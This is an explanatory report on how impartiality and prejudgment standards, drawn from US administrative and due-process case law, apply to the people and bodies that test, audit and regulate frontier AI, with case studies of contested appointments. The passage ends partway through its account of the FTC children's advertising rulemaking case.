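# Prejudgment and impartiality standards for AI safety evaluators and regulators

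## Who judges the safety of AI systems, and what does impartiality mean for them?

Courts, agencies and professions use impartiality standards to decide who is fit to judge a matter. Many of these standards deal with money and family. Others, which are more contested, deal with prejudgment, which means having settled a question before hearing the evidence on it. Both kinds are relevant to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A fairly small number of people test the most capable ("frontier") models, check the companies that build them, write rules for them or advise governments about them. Some of these people have also engaged in advocacy, meaning that they have spoken publicly or signed a statement to urge others to adopt a view about AI. Whether an advocate can also judge fairly depends a good deal on what the job allows them to decide.

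### Four roles

An evaluator tests a model. An auditor checks a company against a standard. A regulator makes rules or imposes sanctions, and a panel member gives advice. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles.

The main civilian evaluator in the United States government is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it recently took its present name. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes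 voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and noted that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. As NIST describes them, the agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements" and do not let the centre stop a release.

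CAISI operates on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform, but it still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

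Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote before the name change, describes a test as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The staff thought the science was too young for a test to certify with confidence that a system is safe. On this view, a test result informs ministers and developers but doesn't bind them.

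METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models or checks their safety practices. It is a nonprofit that publishes its findings so that the public, governments and companies can make their own decisions. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also investigates incidents, which makes its work somewhat like an auditor's. METR cannot make anyone act on its findings, but its methods can reach people who can, because it has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

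That office is part of a regulator, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate such a model itself, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can ignore METR with some harm to its reputation, but it has to comply with a Commission decision against it or go to court.

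The American arrangement is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for determining when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers who join a voluntary framework can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that the order creates no authority for mandatory licensing, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The White House finalised the framework in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how free developers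 are to refuse.

Lawyers distinguish rulemaking, in which an agency makes general rules for the future, from adjudication, in which it decides the facts and duties in a particular party's case. The NSA director does something like both, setting the threshold and then ruling on which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can then catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors between developers and agencies, with the agencies keeping the final decision. This role is close to the auditor's, but the federal scheme does not yet include it.

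Advisory panels have the least formal power. According to ABC News, Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Nobody will be obliged to act on it. Expert advice can still influence the people who test AI systems. The AI Security Institute used the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert survey of the field, to help decide which risks were critical enough to test for.

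### Four complaints

Calling an evaluator or regulator biased can mean any of four things, and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

The most obvious threat to an evaluator's impartiality is a financial stake. An evaluator might own shares in the developer or work for a firm that depends on the developer's fees. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court found that a trial violated due process because the judge stood to gain financially by ruling against one side. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept significant amounts of free model use from the companies, so even an evaluator with a strict rule about money can have other benefits to disclose.

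A personal tie can be a marriage, an old friendship or an old quarrel. The same court found a violation in *Johnson v. Mississippi* (1971), where the judge had earlier lost a lawsuit to one of the parties before him. Financial stakes and personal ties are what people usually mean by a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the outcome rather than an opinion about it.

The suspicion of party loyalty, in the political sense of "party", is that an official will adjust findings to suit the government of the day. Critics raised it when they learned that CAISSI's officials now report informally to a White House office, as two former officials told the Associated Press. This complaint can apply even to an official who has no opinions about AI.

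Prejudgment differs from other threats to impartiality because it concerns what someone thinks. An evaluator with a financial interest can sell her shares. If her husband works for an AI company, her manager can assign her to test only other companies' models. Protection against dismissal gives her some defence against political pressure. None of these measures changes her opinions, and if she has an opinion about AI in general, she will hold it whichever models she tests. If her employer forbids her to voice it, she will still hold it, and the public will lose its best way of knowing that she does.

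### Policy positions and case positions

Opinions also differ in how close they come to the question that an evaluator or regulator has to decide. A policy position is a public view on a general question, such as "Governments should halt frontier training." A case position is a public verdict on a particular company, model or dispute that the speaker may have to judge, such as "This company's new model is dangerous and the company knows it." An evaluator who has written the second statement has announced her conclusion before testing the model.

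The line between holding a view on an issue and being biased against a party is less clear than the definitions suggest. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a call to halt such training affects a few firms that any informed reader could name. A similar problem arose in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), a case about judicial elections that contains the U.S. Supreme Court's leading discussion of impartiality. Justice Stevens, dissenting, gave the example of a candidate who boasts of an unbroken record of upholding rape convictions. On its face the boast is about a type of case, but the majority accepted that such speech may well show bias against future defendants.

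Institutions hold policy positions too. One of the tasks listed on CAISI's NIST page is guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. METR explains its mission by citing the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI systems, which is a claim more about risk than law, but hardly a neutral one. Staff at either organisation therefore work under a published view of the subject even if they have expressed none of their own, and a ban on advocacy by individuals would not affect these institutional statements.

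### Three senses of impartiality

*White* is useful here mainly for its definitions of impartiality. Minnesota elects its judges, and a state judicial conduct rule barred candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal or political issues. Gregory Wersal, a candidate for the state's supreme court, challenged the rule as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of speech. State officials replied that the rule preserved impartiality. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, complained that nobody had defined the word, and he set out three possible meanings.

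The root meaning of impartiality is a lack of bias for or against either party. An impartial judge in this sense applies the law the same way to every litigant. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that Minnesota's rule barely served this aim, since it restricted speech about issues, not speech about particular parties. A judge who has announced a view of the law will probably rule against anyone who argues against that view, regardless of who they are.

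A less common meaning of impartiality is a lack of preconceptions about the legal question, which would give each side an equal chance of persuading the court. The majority held that this could not be a compelling aim, because judges without such preconceptions are almost impossible to find and would be undesirable anyway. Scalia quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Rehnquist wrote that a mind entirely blank on constitutional law would be "evidence of lack of qualification, not lack of bias".

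The remaining sense of impartiality is open-mindedness. An open-minded judge may start with firm views, but he considers opposing ones and can still be persuaded. He owes each litigant some chance of winning the point, though not an equal chance. The majority said this quality may well be desirable in judges. It did not decide whether protecting it could justify a ban on speech, because Minnesota's rule had such large gaps that open-mindedness could not have been its purpose. Under the rule, a candidate could state a view the day before he entered the race and repeat it after he won, as long as no case on the point was pending.

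The ruling concerned what candidates may say in an election. It set no test for removing an official from a decision, and four justices dissented. The three meanings are still useful for AI, where people use the word just as loosely.

An expert can be unbiased between parties, and outsiders can partly check this by comparing how an evaluator treated similar results from different developers. But if having no preconceptions means having no view of how dangerous frontier models are, no expert can meet that standard, since anyone who knows enough to test one will already have formed a view. Scalia's argument needs some care when applied to evaluators, because he was writing about preconceptions of law and evaluators mostly find facts. General expectations about what models can do are part of an evaluator's competence, but a firm belief about what a particular model can do before it has been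 tested is a worse kind of preconception.

Experts can also be open-minded. Other people can't observe this directly, so they infer it from what the expert has said, which is an unreliable guide. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that a judge feels more bound by a campaign remark than by a reasoned opinion in an earlier case. By the same logic, an evaluator may find it harder to contradict a test report she published as part of her job than a letter she once signed.

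### The signatory and the sceptic

Suppose a government agency tests frontier models before their release. One of its evaluators has signed a public letter calling for a halt to frontier training. Another has said publicly that the fears behind such calls are unfounded. The agency assigns both to test a new model. Neither owns shares in the developer, has friends there or cares which party governs, and neither has ever commented on the company or the model.

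The developer objects to the signatory and a campaign group objects to the sceptic, both alleging prejudgment because of the evaluator's policy position. Neither objection concerns bias between parties, since the signatory might be equally severe with every developer and the sceptic equally lenient. That consistency will not comfort the developer much, and it does not help the public, who are not a party to the test but bear the risk if the sceptic is wrong. Both evaluators have preconceptions. The dispute is about whether they are open-minded, that is, whether any result could lead the signatory to report that this model poses little danger, or the sceptic to report that it poses a great deal.

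The sceptic's statement bears more directly on what the test is meant to determine, because it is a factual claim or close to one. The signatory has recommended a policy, and she could favour a halt while expecting this particular model to be harmless. Yet people who worry about advocacy are perhaps more likely to notice a signature on a letter than a dismissive remark.

An evaluator's opinions could affect the work at several points. Evaluators at the AI Security Institute choose which risks to test for. They also decide how much effort to spend drawing out a model's abilities by rewording prompts, retraining the model or giving it tools. An evaluator who stops early may record a lower capability than the model has. Human experts grade some of the answers. Under the institute's pilot scheme, slower expert testing follows when quick automated tests find something "concerning or surprising",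 and the signatory and the sceptic will be surprised by different things. The institute hopes eventually to define in advance which results count as crossing a danger threshold. That would give the two of them less discretion in interpreting the scores, but about as much as before in deciding how much effort to spend drawing out the model's abilities.

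## Whose impartiality has been challenged, and on what grounds?

The signatory and the sceptic are invented, but Britain and the United States have had several real disputes like theirs since 2023. Most of the people challenged were evaluators who take catastrophic AI risks seriously. Officials who think those risks are exaggerated have also drawn complaints, but usually of a different kind.

### Ian Hogarth

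In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Earlier that year he had published an essay urging a slowdown in the race to build more powerful AI. He also owned shares in several AI companies.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives the terms he agreed with its most senior civil servant for handling his shares. The department decided that four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his holdings in all of them except Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in a fifth company, Faculty, which the department considered out of scope. The sale prices reflected the holdings' value when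 he became chair, so he could not profit from later events at the companies.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but recused himself from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

None of these terms covers Hogarth's opinions. The code of conduct for board members of public bodies requires them to declare non-financial interests, and one could argue that a published call for a slowdown is one. The department evidently didn't read the code that way, because it listed his other relevant interests as "None declared". The agreement therefore dealt with only one of two possible sources of bias. Selling his shares in Anthropic removed a reason to go easy on the company, but someone who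 wants AI companies to slow down may still be inclined to treat it severely.

### Paul Christiano

In the United States, an agency's own staff objected to a prospective appointee's outlook. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported in 2024 that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign after hearing that the new US AI Safety Institute was about to hire Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Some also accept longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should come first.

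According to VentureBeat, the employees feared that these associations could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and gave no figure for how many employees had made the threat. One source also alleged that managers had rushed Christiano through the hiring process in secret, which is a complaint about procedure rather than his views.

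The worry about objectivity had some basis. Critics of effective altruism say its focus on extinction draws effort away from harms that people can already measure, such as biased systems and misinformation. NIST is a measurement agency, and a head of safety has some say over what it measures. The critics worried more that Christiano would choose the wrong tests than that he would misreport the results.

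SiliconANGLE (2024) reported a more specific opinion. On a podcast the year before, Christiano had put the chance that humanity's AI ambitions would end in doom at 50/50. That is a claim about risk, so it bears more closely on an evaluator's work than a call for a pause would. It is still weak evidence of a closed mind, because someone who gives even odds thinks the danger is serious but doesn't claim to know how things will turn out.

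Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice, telling VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order had assigned to the institute. But he understood the scientists' apprehension, because testing for hypothetical risks was new to NIST. He hoped the Secretary of Commerce would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

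Secretary Raimondo did not change her mind. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models. Raimondo called him and the other appointees "the best in their fields". The department described his career, including running a team at OpenAI and launching the evaluation project that became METR, but did not mention his views on risk or announce any conditions on his work.

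A conflict-of-interest rule would most obviously cover Christiano's time at OpenAI, since the institute was going to test OpenAI's models, but the objections VentureBeat reported were about his philosophy and his hiring. He kept the job through a change of president. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still listed him as head of AI safety and counted him among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large backer of AI safety work, so the publication is not a neutral judge of his merits.

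### Collin Burns

By April 2026 the institute had become CAISI. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, but he was out of the job within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Her article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, which her outlet, the Daily Signal, later corrected. The Washington Post instead reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeated that account. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the administration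 had "ousted" Burns four days into his tenure. Most later reports also give four days, but they may share a source, since Khanna (2026) cited the Post.

The difference affects how much explanation the government owed. A department that changes its mind about a candidate seldom has to give reasons, but people will want to know why it removed a serving director. Khanna asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications". In its public statement in April, the department had praised Fall's scientific leadership and identified no fault in Burns.

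Burns was reportedly removed because of a tie to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government at the time. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. No account of the removal attributes it to anything Burns had said about AI.

A former Anthropic employee might well favour the company, and an agency could reasonably keep him away from its models. But two details suggest that such bias was not the administration's main concern. First, Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports give no sign that anyone in government minded. Second, the administration's hostility to Anthropic did not last. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said in September, "We trust Anthropic", and explained that the company had done what the administration asked. That reconciliation would not have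 weakened Burns's ties to his former colleagues. If it would still have made him acceptable, the objection to him was closer to the complaint about party loyalty than to a conflict of interest. This remains an inference, because the administration never published its reasons.

Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported in July that Fall was also leaving, after three months. A Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary, while Khanna's letter treated his departure as another removal by the White House. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Nobody in these reports accused Fall of bias. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre.

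### METR's staff

The complaints about METR came in September 2026, when its role was about to grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that frontier AI companies take in embedded evaluators, third-party staff who work inside a company with access similar to that of employees. He gave METR as an example.

The timing was bad for any group linked to effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had begun targeting the movement. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics of the attack called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

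Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out some METR staff for closeness to effective altruism and to the companies they would be checking. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

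METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation ended. The timing is a good answer to the charge that the investigator's spouse was on the board during the investigation. METR did not address the concern about effective altruism, and it is hard to see what evidence could resolve it. Other defenders told Curi that AI research has always been a small world, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to testing frontier models.

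The blogger SE Gyges (2026) pressed the complaint about ties harder in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. He argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic altogether. He also thought METR had too few staff, and pointed out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. None of these objections depends on what METR's staff believe about the dangers of AI.

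In November, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) extended the challenge to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He found the same people on several boards and staff lists, and the same effective altruist money behind many of the organisations. The head of Guidelight, a member organisation, had earlier been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, for example. Bak-Coleman has a strong view of the risk himself, and perhaps a policy view too, since he opened by calling the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a "crank" claim. But his evidence is about jobs and donors, which readers can check whether or not they share his view of the risk.

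Critics have also made the argument about donors against government officials. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) examined Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, and staff he had brought in. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major investor in Anthropic had funded, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. The financial link was indirect, since the Examiner's complaint was about who funded the nonprofit, not about shares that Matheny held.

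Anthropic went ahead with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defined independence as having no equity in the company under evaluation and no financial or operational dependence on it. Under that definition, friendships and beliefs do not obviously compromise independence.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that METR published the next month: Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, so it counts a little against the suspicion that METR protects its friends. It is not evidence against the suspicion of prejudgment, because people who already feared rapid AI progress would not have been surprised by the result.

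### David Sacks and other officials

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's first "AI czar" and later advised the White House from outside. He has favoured light regulation as openly as Hogarth favoured a slowdown. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) linked the president's "accelerationist" approach to the people around *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

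Sacks has also taken positions on specific cases. He publicly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. Amodei's reply, as described in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, mostly defended the company's conduct. He said that Anthropic had backed a California AI safety bill only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers, and he cited studies that had not found its models "uniquely politically biased". In July 2026 Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" and argued that a proposed restriction on Chinese models would mainly help them.

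Critics of Sacks objected most strongly to his financial interests. The White House had granted him waivers from the federal conflict-of-interest law so that he could advise on AI while keeping some of his technology investments. Hogarth, by contrast, had to give up any gain from the investments his department thought relevant. Neither arrangement addressed what the two men had said in public.

One can fairly argue that Sacks need not be as impartial as Christiano. A president's adviser is there to advance the president's policy, and voters can remove the president, whereas an evaluator's findings are supposed to be the same whoever wins the election. On this argument, it makes little sense to demand that an adviser hold no strong policy positions.

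The argument is weaker when political officials decide about a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. According to Transformer, the order came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of the models days earlier, but its work had little effect on the outcome. Transformer did not report which side Sacks took on the order, so its account does not show that his quarrel with Anthropic influenced the result. Still, he had a say in a decision about a company he had publicly attacked.

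Hegseth is a plainer example. He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is a finding about one named company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that he had been public about his disdain for Anthropic, and quoted a source who contrasted him with Bessent, "the more reasonable actor". The source's complaint was about temperament and hostility to a party, so it concerned impartiality in what *White* calls its root meaning.

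### CAISSI and the White House

The latest dispute concerns an institution, CAISSI, and its informal reporting line to the White House. Two former officials described the arrangement to the Associated Press in a story that ABC News carried in November 2026. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

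Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts. Defenders of the arrangement said being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

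The defenders have a point that independence does not help an office protect the public if nobody consults it, and CAISI's tests had counted for little in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models. But recent events at the centre give the critics' fear some support. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with three companies without explaining why. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report, administration officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports while the government carried out the president's executive order. Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had called for that research. Outsiders therefore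 have less to check if someone changes a result, although none of this shows that anyone has.

This complaint is about party loyalty, and replacing the staff would not fix it. If a political office could decide whether to publish the results, a technician with no opinions about AI would be in the same position as Christiano. Transformer reported on a bill that would write the centre's role into law, partly to protect it from political influence. This would make the centre's place in government more secure regardless of its employees' beliefs.

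### Opinions and written standards

Opinion was rarely the only stated ground in these disputes. Christiano's case comes closest, but VentureBeat's sources also cited his association with a movement and the way managers had hired him. Burns was reportedly removed because of a former employer. METR's critics cited beliefs along with marriages, friendships, jobs and donors. The label "effective altruist" adds to the difficulty because it can refer to a person's opinions, their friends or the source of their salary. Someone who objects to an evaluator as an effective altruist may mean any of these, and selling shares or stepping aside from a case would help with only some of them.

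Written standards played a small part in these challenges. Hogarth's agreement applied a written standard to his investments. The NIST employees, as reported, cited no rule that Christiano's views would break, and the Commerce Department cited none when it replaced Burns. SE Gyges borrowed his test from accountancy, whose rules do not bind METR. The AI Evaluator Forum has a written standard for independence, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticised it for gaps on past employment, ownership, family, future access and donors, but did not list evaluators' public opinions about AI as a gap.

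## When does American law remove an official for having made up their mind?

Whether American law disqualifies an official for having made up their mind depends on what they are deciding. An official who is judging a particular company can be disqualified for saying too much about the case beforehand. But an official who is writing a general rule can campaign for it in public and still vote on it, unless an opponent proves that nothing could change their mind. Most of the leading cases involve the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a five-member agency that both judges companies and writes general rules to prevent unfair competition and deceptive advertising.

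### Why adjudication gets the stricter rule

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to hold some kind of hearing before it takes a person's life, liberty or property. Kuehn (2015), in *Bias in Environmental Agency Decision Making*, explained that this guarantee of due process covers decisions about individuals that depend on the facts of each case, not policies that affect a whole class. A doctor who may lose his license can therefore demand a fair judge, but a manufacturer facing the same new regulation as its competitors generally has to look to Congress and the voters for protection.

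The two jobs also require different kinds of facts. An adjudicator mostly needs what lawyers call adjudicative facts, such as who did what, when and with what motive. A rule-maker mostly needs legislative facts, which are general facts that help in choosing a policy, such as whether children under five can tell an advertisement from a programme. An adjudicator who makes up their mind about the adjudicative facts in advance has more or less decided the case. Legislative facts often involve predictions and estimates of risk, and few people could run an agency without some view of them.

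Congress drew a similar line in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Hogan noted in *FTC Rulemaking* that the Act provides for removing a biased official from a formal hearing but has no comparable standard for informal rulemaking. Separate federal ethics rules cover money and relationships.

### What an adjudicator may say

American law allows even an adjudicator to start with firm opinions. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused cement producers of using a shared pricing formula to avoid competition. Each producer quoted the price at an agreed "basing point" plus the rail freight from there, so a buyer got the same quote from every seller, whatever the actual cost of delivery. Long before the FTC filed its complaint, some of its members had told Congress and the president that they considered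 this system equivalent to illegal price-fixing. One producer, Marquette, asked the whole Commission to step aside.

The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that every commissioner held this opinion and still found no reason to disqualify them. Their earlier investigations did not mean that their minds were "irrevocably closed", and the producers had been free to present evidence and arguments at the hearings. Congress had also provided no substitutes, so disqualifying the commissioners would have left nobody to hear the case. An agency that studied and reported on a practice, as Congress required, could then no longer issue orders against it. The justices added that judges often try the same case twice, and that the Constitution could not demand more of commissioners than of judges.

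The two leading examples of what an adjudicator may not say come from Paul Rand Dixon, who became FTC chairman in March 1961. The agency was then pursuing Texaco over commissions that the tyre company Goodrich paid it for promoting Goodrich tyres, batteries and accessories to its petrol dealers. In July 1961, while the case was before a hearing examiner, Dixon spoke to a convention of petrol retailers in Denver. He told them, "You know the practices", and gave a list that included commissions on tyres, batteries and accessories. He then said, "You know the companies", and named ten, including Texaco and Goodrich. He later refused to withdraw from the case and took part in the order against both companies.

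The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, held in *Texaco, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964) that Dixon's participation had denied the companies due process. The court thought a disinterested reader of his speech could hardly fail to conclude that he had in some measure already decided that Texaco had broken the law. It also found too little evidence to support the FTC's order. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment on other grounds in *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1965). Nobody had asked the Supreme Court to review Dixon's disqualification, and it sent the case back to the FTC to continue without him.

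Dixon's later speech was less direct. The FTC had charged the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools with deceptive advertising, partly for claiming that their courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. After sixteen days of hearings and 52 witnesses, a hearing examiner dismissed every charge. The FTC's lawyers appealed to the commissioners. In March 1968, while the appeal was pending, Dixon gave a speech to a newspaper association in which he asked about the ethics of carrying advertisements that promised readers they could become "an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". In October he and his colleagues reversed the examiner on six of the thirteen charges.

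In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970), the D.C. Circuit asked whether "a disinterested observer may conclude" that the agency had to some extent decided a particular case, on its facts as well as its law, before hearing it. This is an apprehension-of-bias standard, which asks whether an informed, reasonable observer would doubt the decision-maker's fairness. The school did not have to prove what Dixon was thinking. Dixon had not named the school, and the FTC's lawyers argued that he was talking about two cases the agency had decided in 1964, but the judges thought the timing would lead an observer to connect his remarks with the pending case.

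The judges objected to such speeches because a commissioner who has taken a position in public may find it hard to reach a different conclusion later, even if the record calls for one. They distinguished the speech from a press release announcing that the FTC has "reason to believe" a company has broken the law, which they had allowed in an earlier ruling on the same complaint. The FTC had a majority without Dixon's vote, but the judges still sent the case back because nobody can measure how much one member influences the others. They also faulted the commissioners for disregarding the testimony from the hearings.

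The cement commissioners and Dixon had all formed a view before deciding, but several differences may explain why only Dixon could not stay. The cement commissioners had expressed their views in official reports and testimony before there was a case, while Dixon expressed his to outside audiences during one. In Denver he spoke to the people whom the companies had allegedly mistreated and came close to promising them a result. Removing him also left four other commissioners to decide the case.

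An agency can investigate someone and then judge them without anyone making a speech. Wisconsin's medical licensing board, for example, suspected a doctor named Duane Larkin of practising under another name and splitting fees. It held an investigative hearing, then planned another hearing on whether to suspend his licence. After a lower court stopped that hearing, the board formally found probable cause to believe he had broken the law.

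In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a board could find probable cause against Larkin and then decide his case without violating due process. The Court presumed that adjudicators are honest and required the challenger to show that the risk of bias was too great. A finding of probable cause is provisional, so the board could later clear Larkin without admitting a mistake. But the justices left room for a different answer if an early view of the facts, formed without hearing the other side, "foreclosed fair and effective consideration" later. They also said the risk is usually too great in some situations, such as when the adjudicator has money at stake or a party has personally abused the adjudicator.

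*Hortonville Joint School District v. Hortonville Education Association* (1976) concerned a school board whose role in a labour dispute made its position plain. The board had negotiated with its teachers for months without agreement. The teachers went on strike in March 1974, although teacher strikes were illegal in Wisconsin, and about two weeks later the board dismissed those still out. The dismissed teachers argued that the board could not fairly judge a strike it had helped to provoke.

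A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The board members had no personal or financial stake comparable to that of the judge in *Tumey*, and negotiating was part of their legal duty. The teachers admitted being on strike, so the board had no factual dispute to resolve on that point. The majority considered the remaining choice, how best to serve the schools, a policy decision rather than an adjudicative one. Three justices dissented because they thought Wisconsin law might require the board to judge whether dismissal was reasonable in light of the board's own conduct. They would have sent the case back to the state's supreme court to decide that question.

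The way a court classifies a decision can therefore settle the dispute. Lower courts have also been inconsistent about which remarks disqualify an official. Kuehn contrasted two landfill cases. In Louisiana, a court removed an agency head who had called a permit application a "political hot potato". In Illinois, a court let a decision stand although a county board member had told a newspaper before a hearing that residents "have had enough of landfills", a remark that seems to show more prejudgment than the Louisiana one.

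### The children's advertising case

The main authority on rulemaking is the D.C. Circuit's *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). The case arose because a later FTC chairman, Michael Pertschuk, campaigned against television advertising aimed at children.

In October 1977 Pertschuk said on the *Today* show that he had "serious doubt" whether any television advertising should be directed at pre-school children. When asked if he wanted a complete ban, he answered "not necessarily". The following week he told a conference of Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, that advertisers exploited children's trust for gain. He spoke of the "moral myopia" of children's advertising and asked why it was not unfair and therefore unlawful. But he also said the agency should hear from parents, teachers and doctors, and should be "rigorous and open-minded"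 about law and fact.

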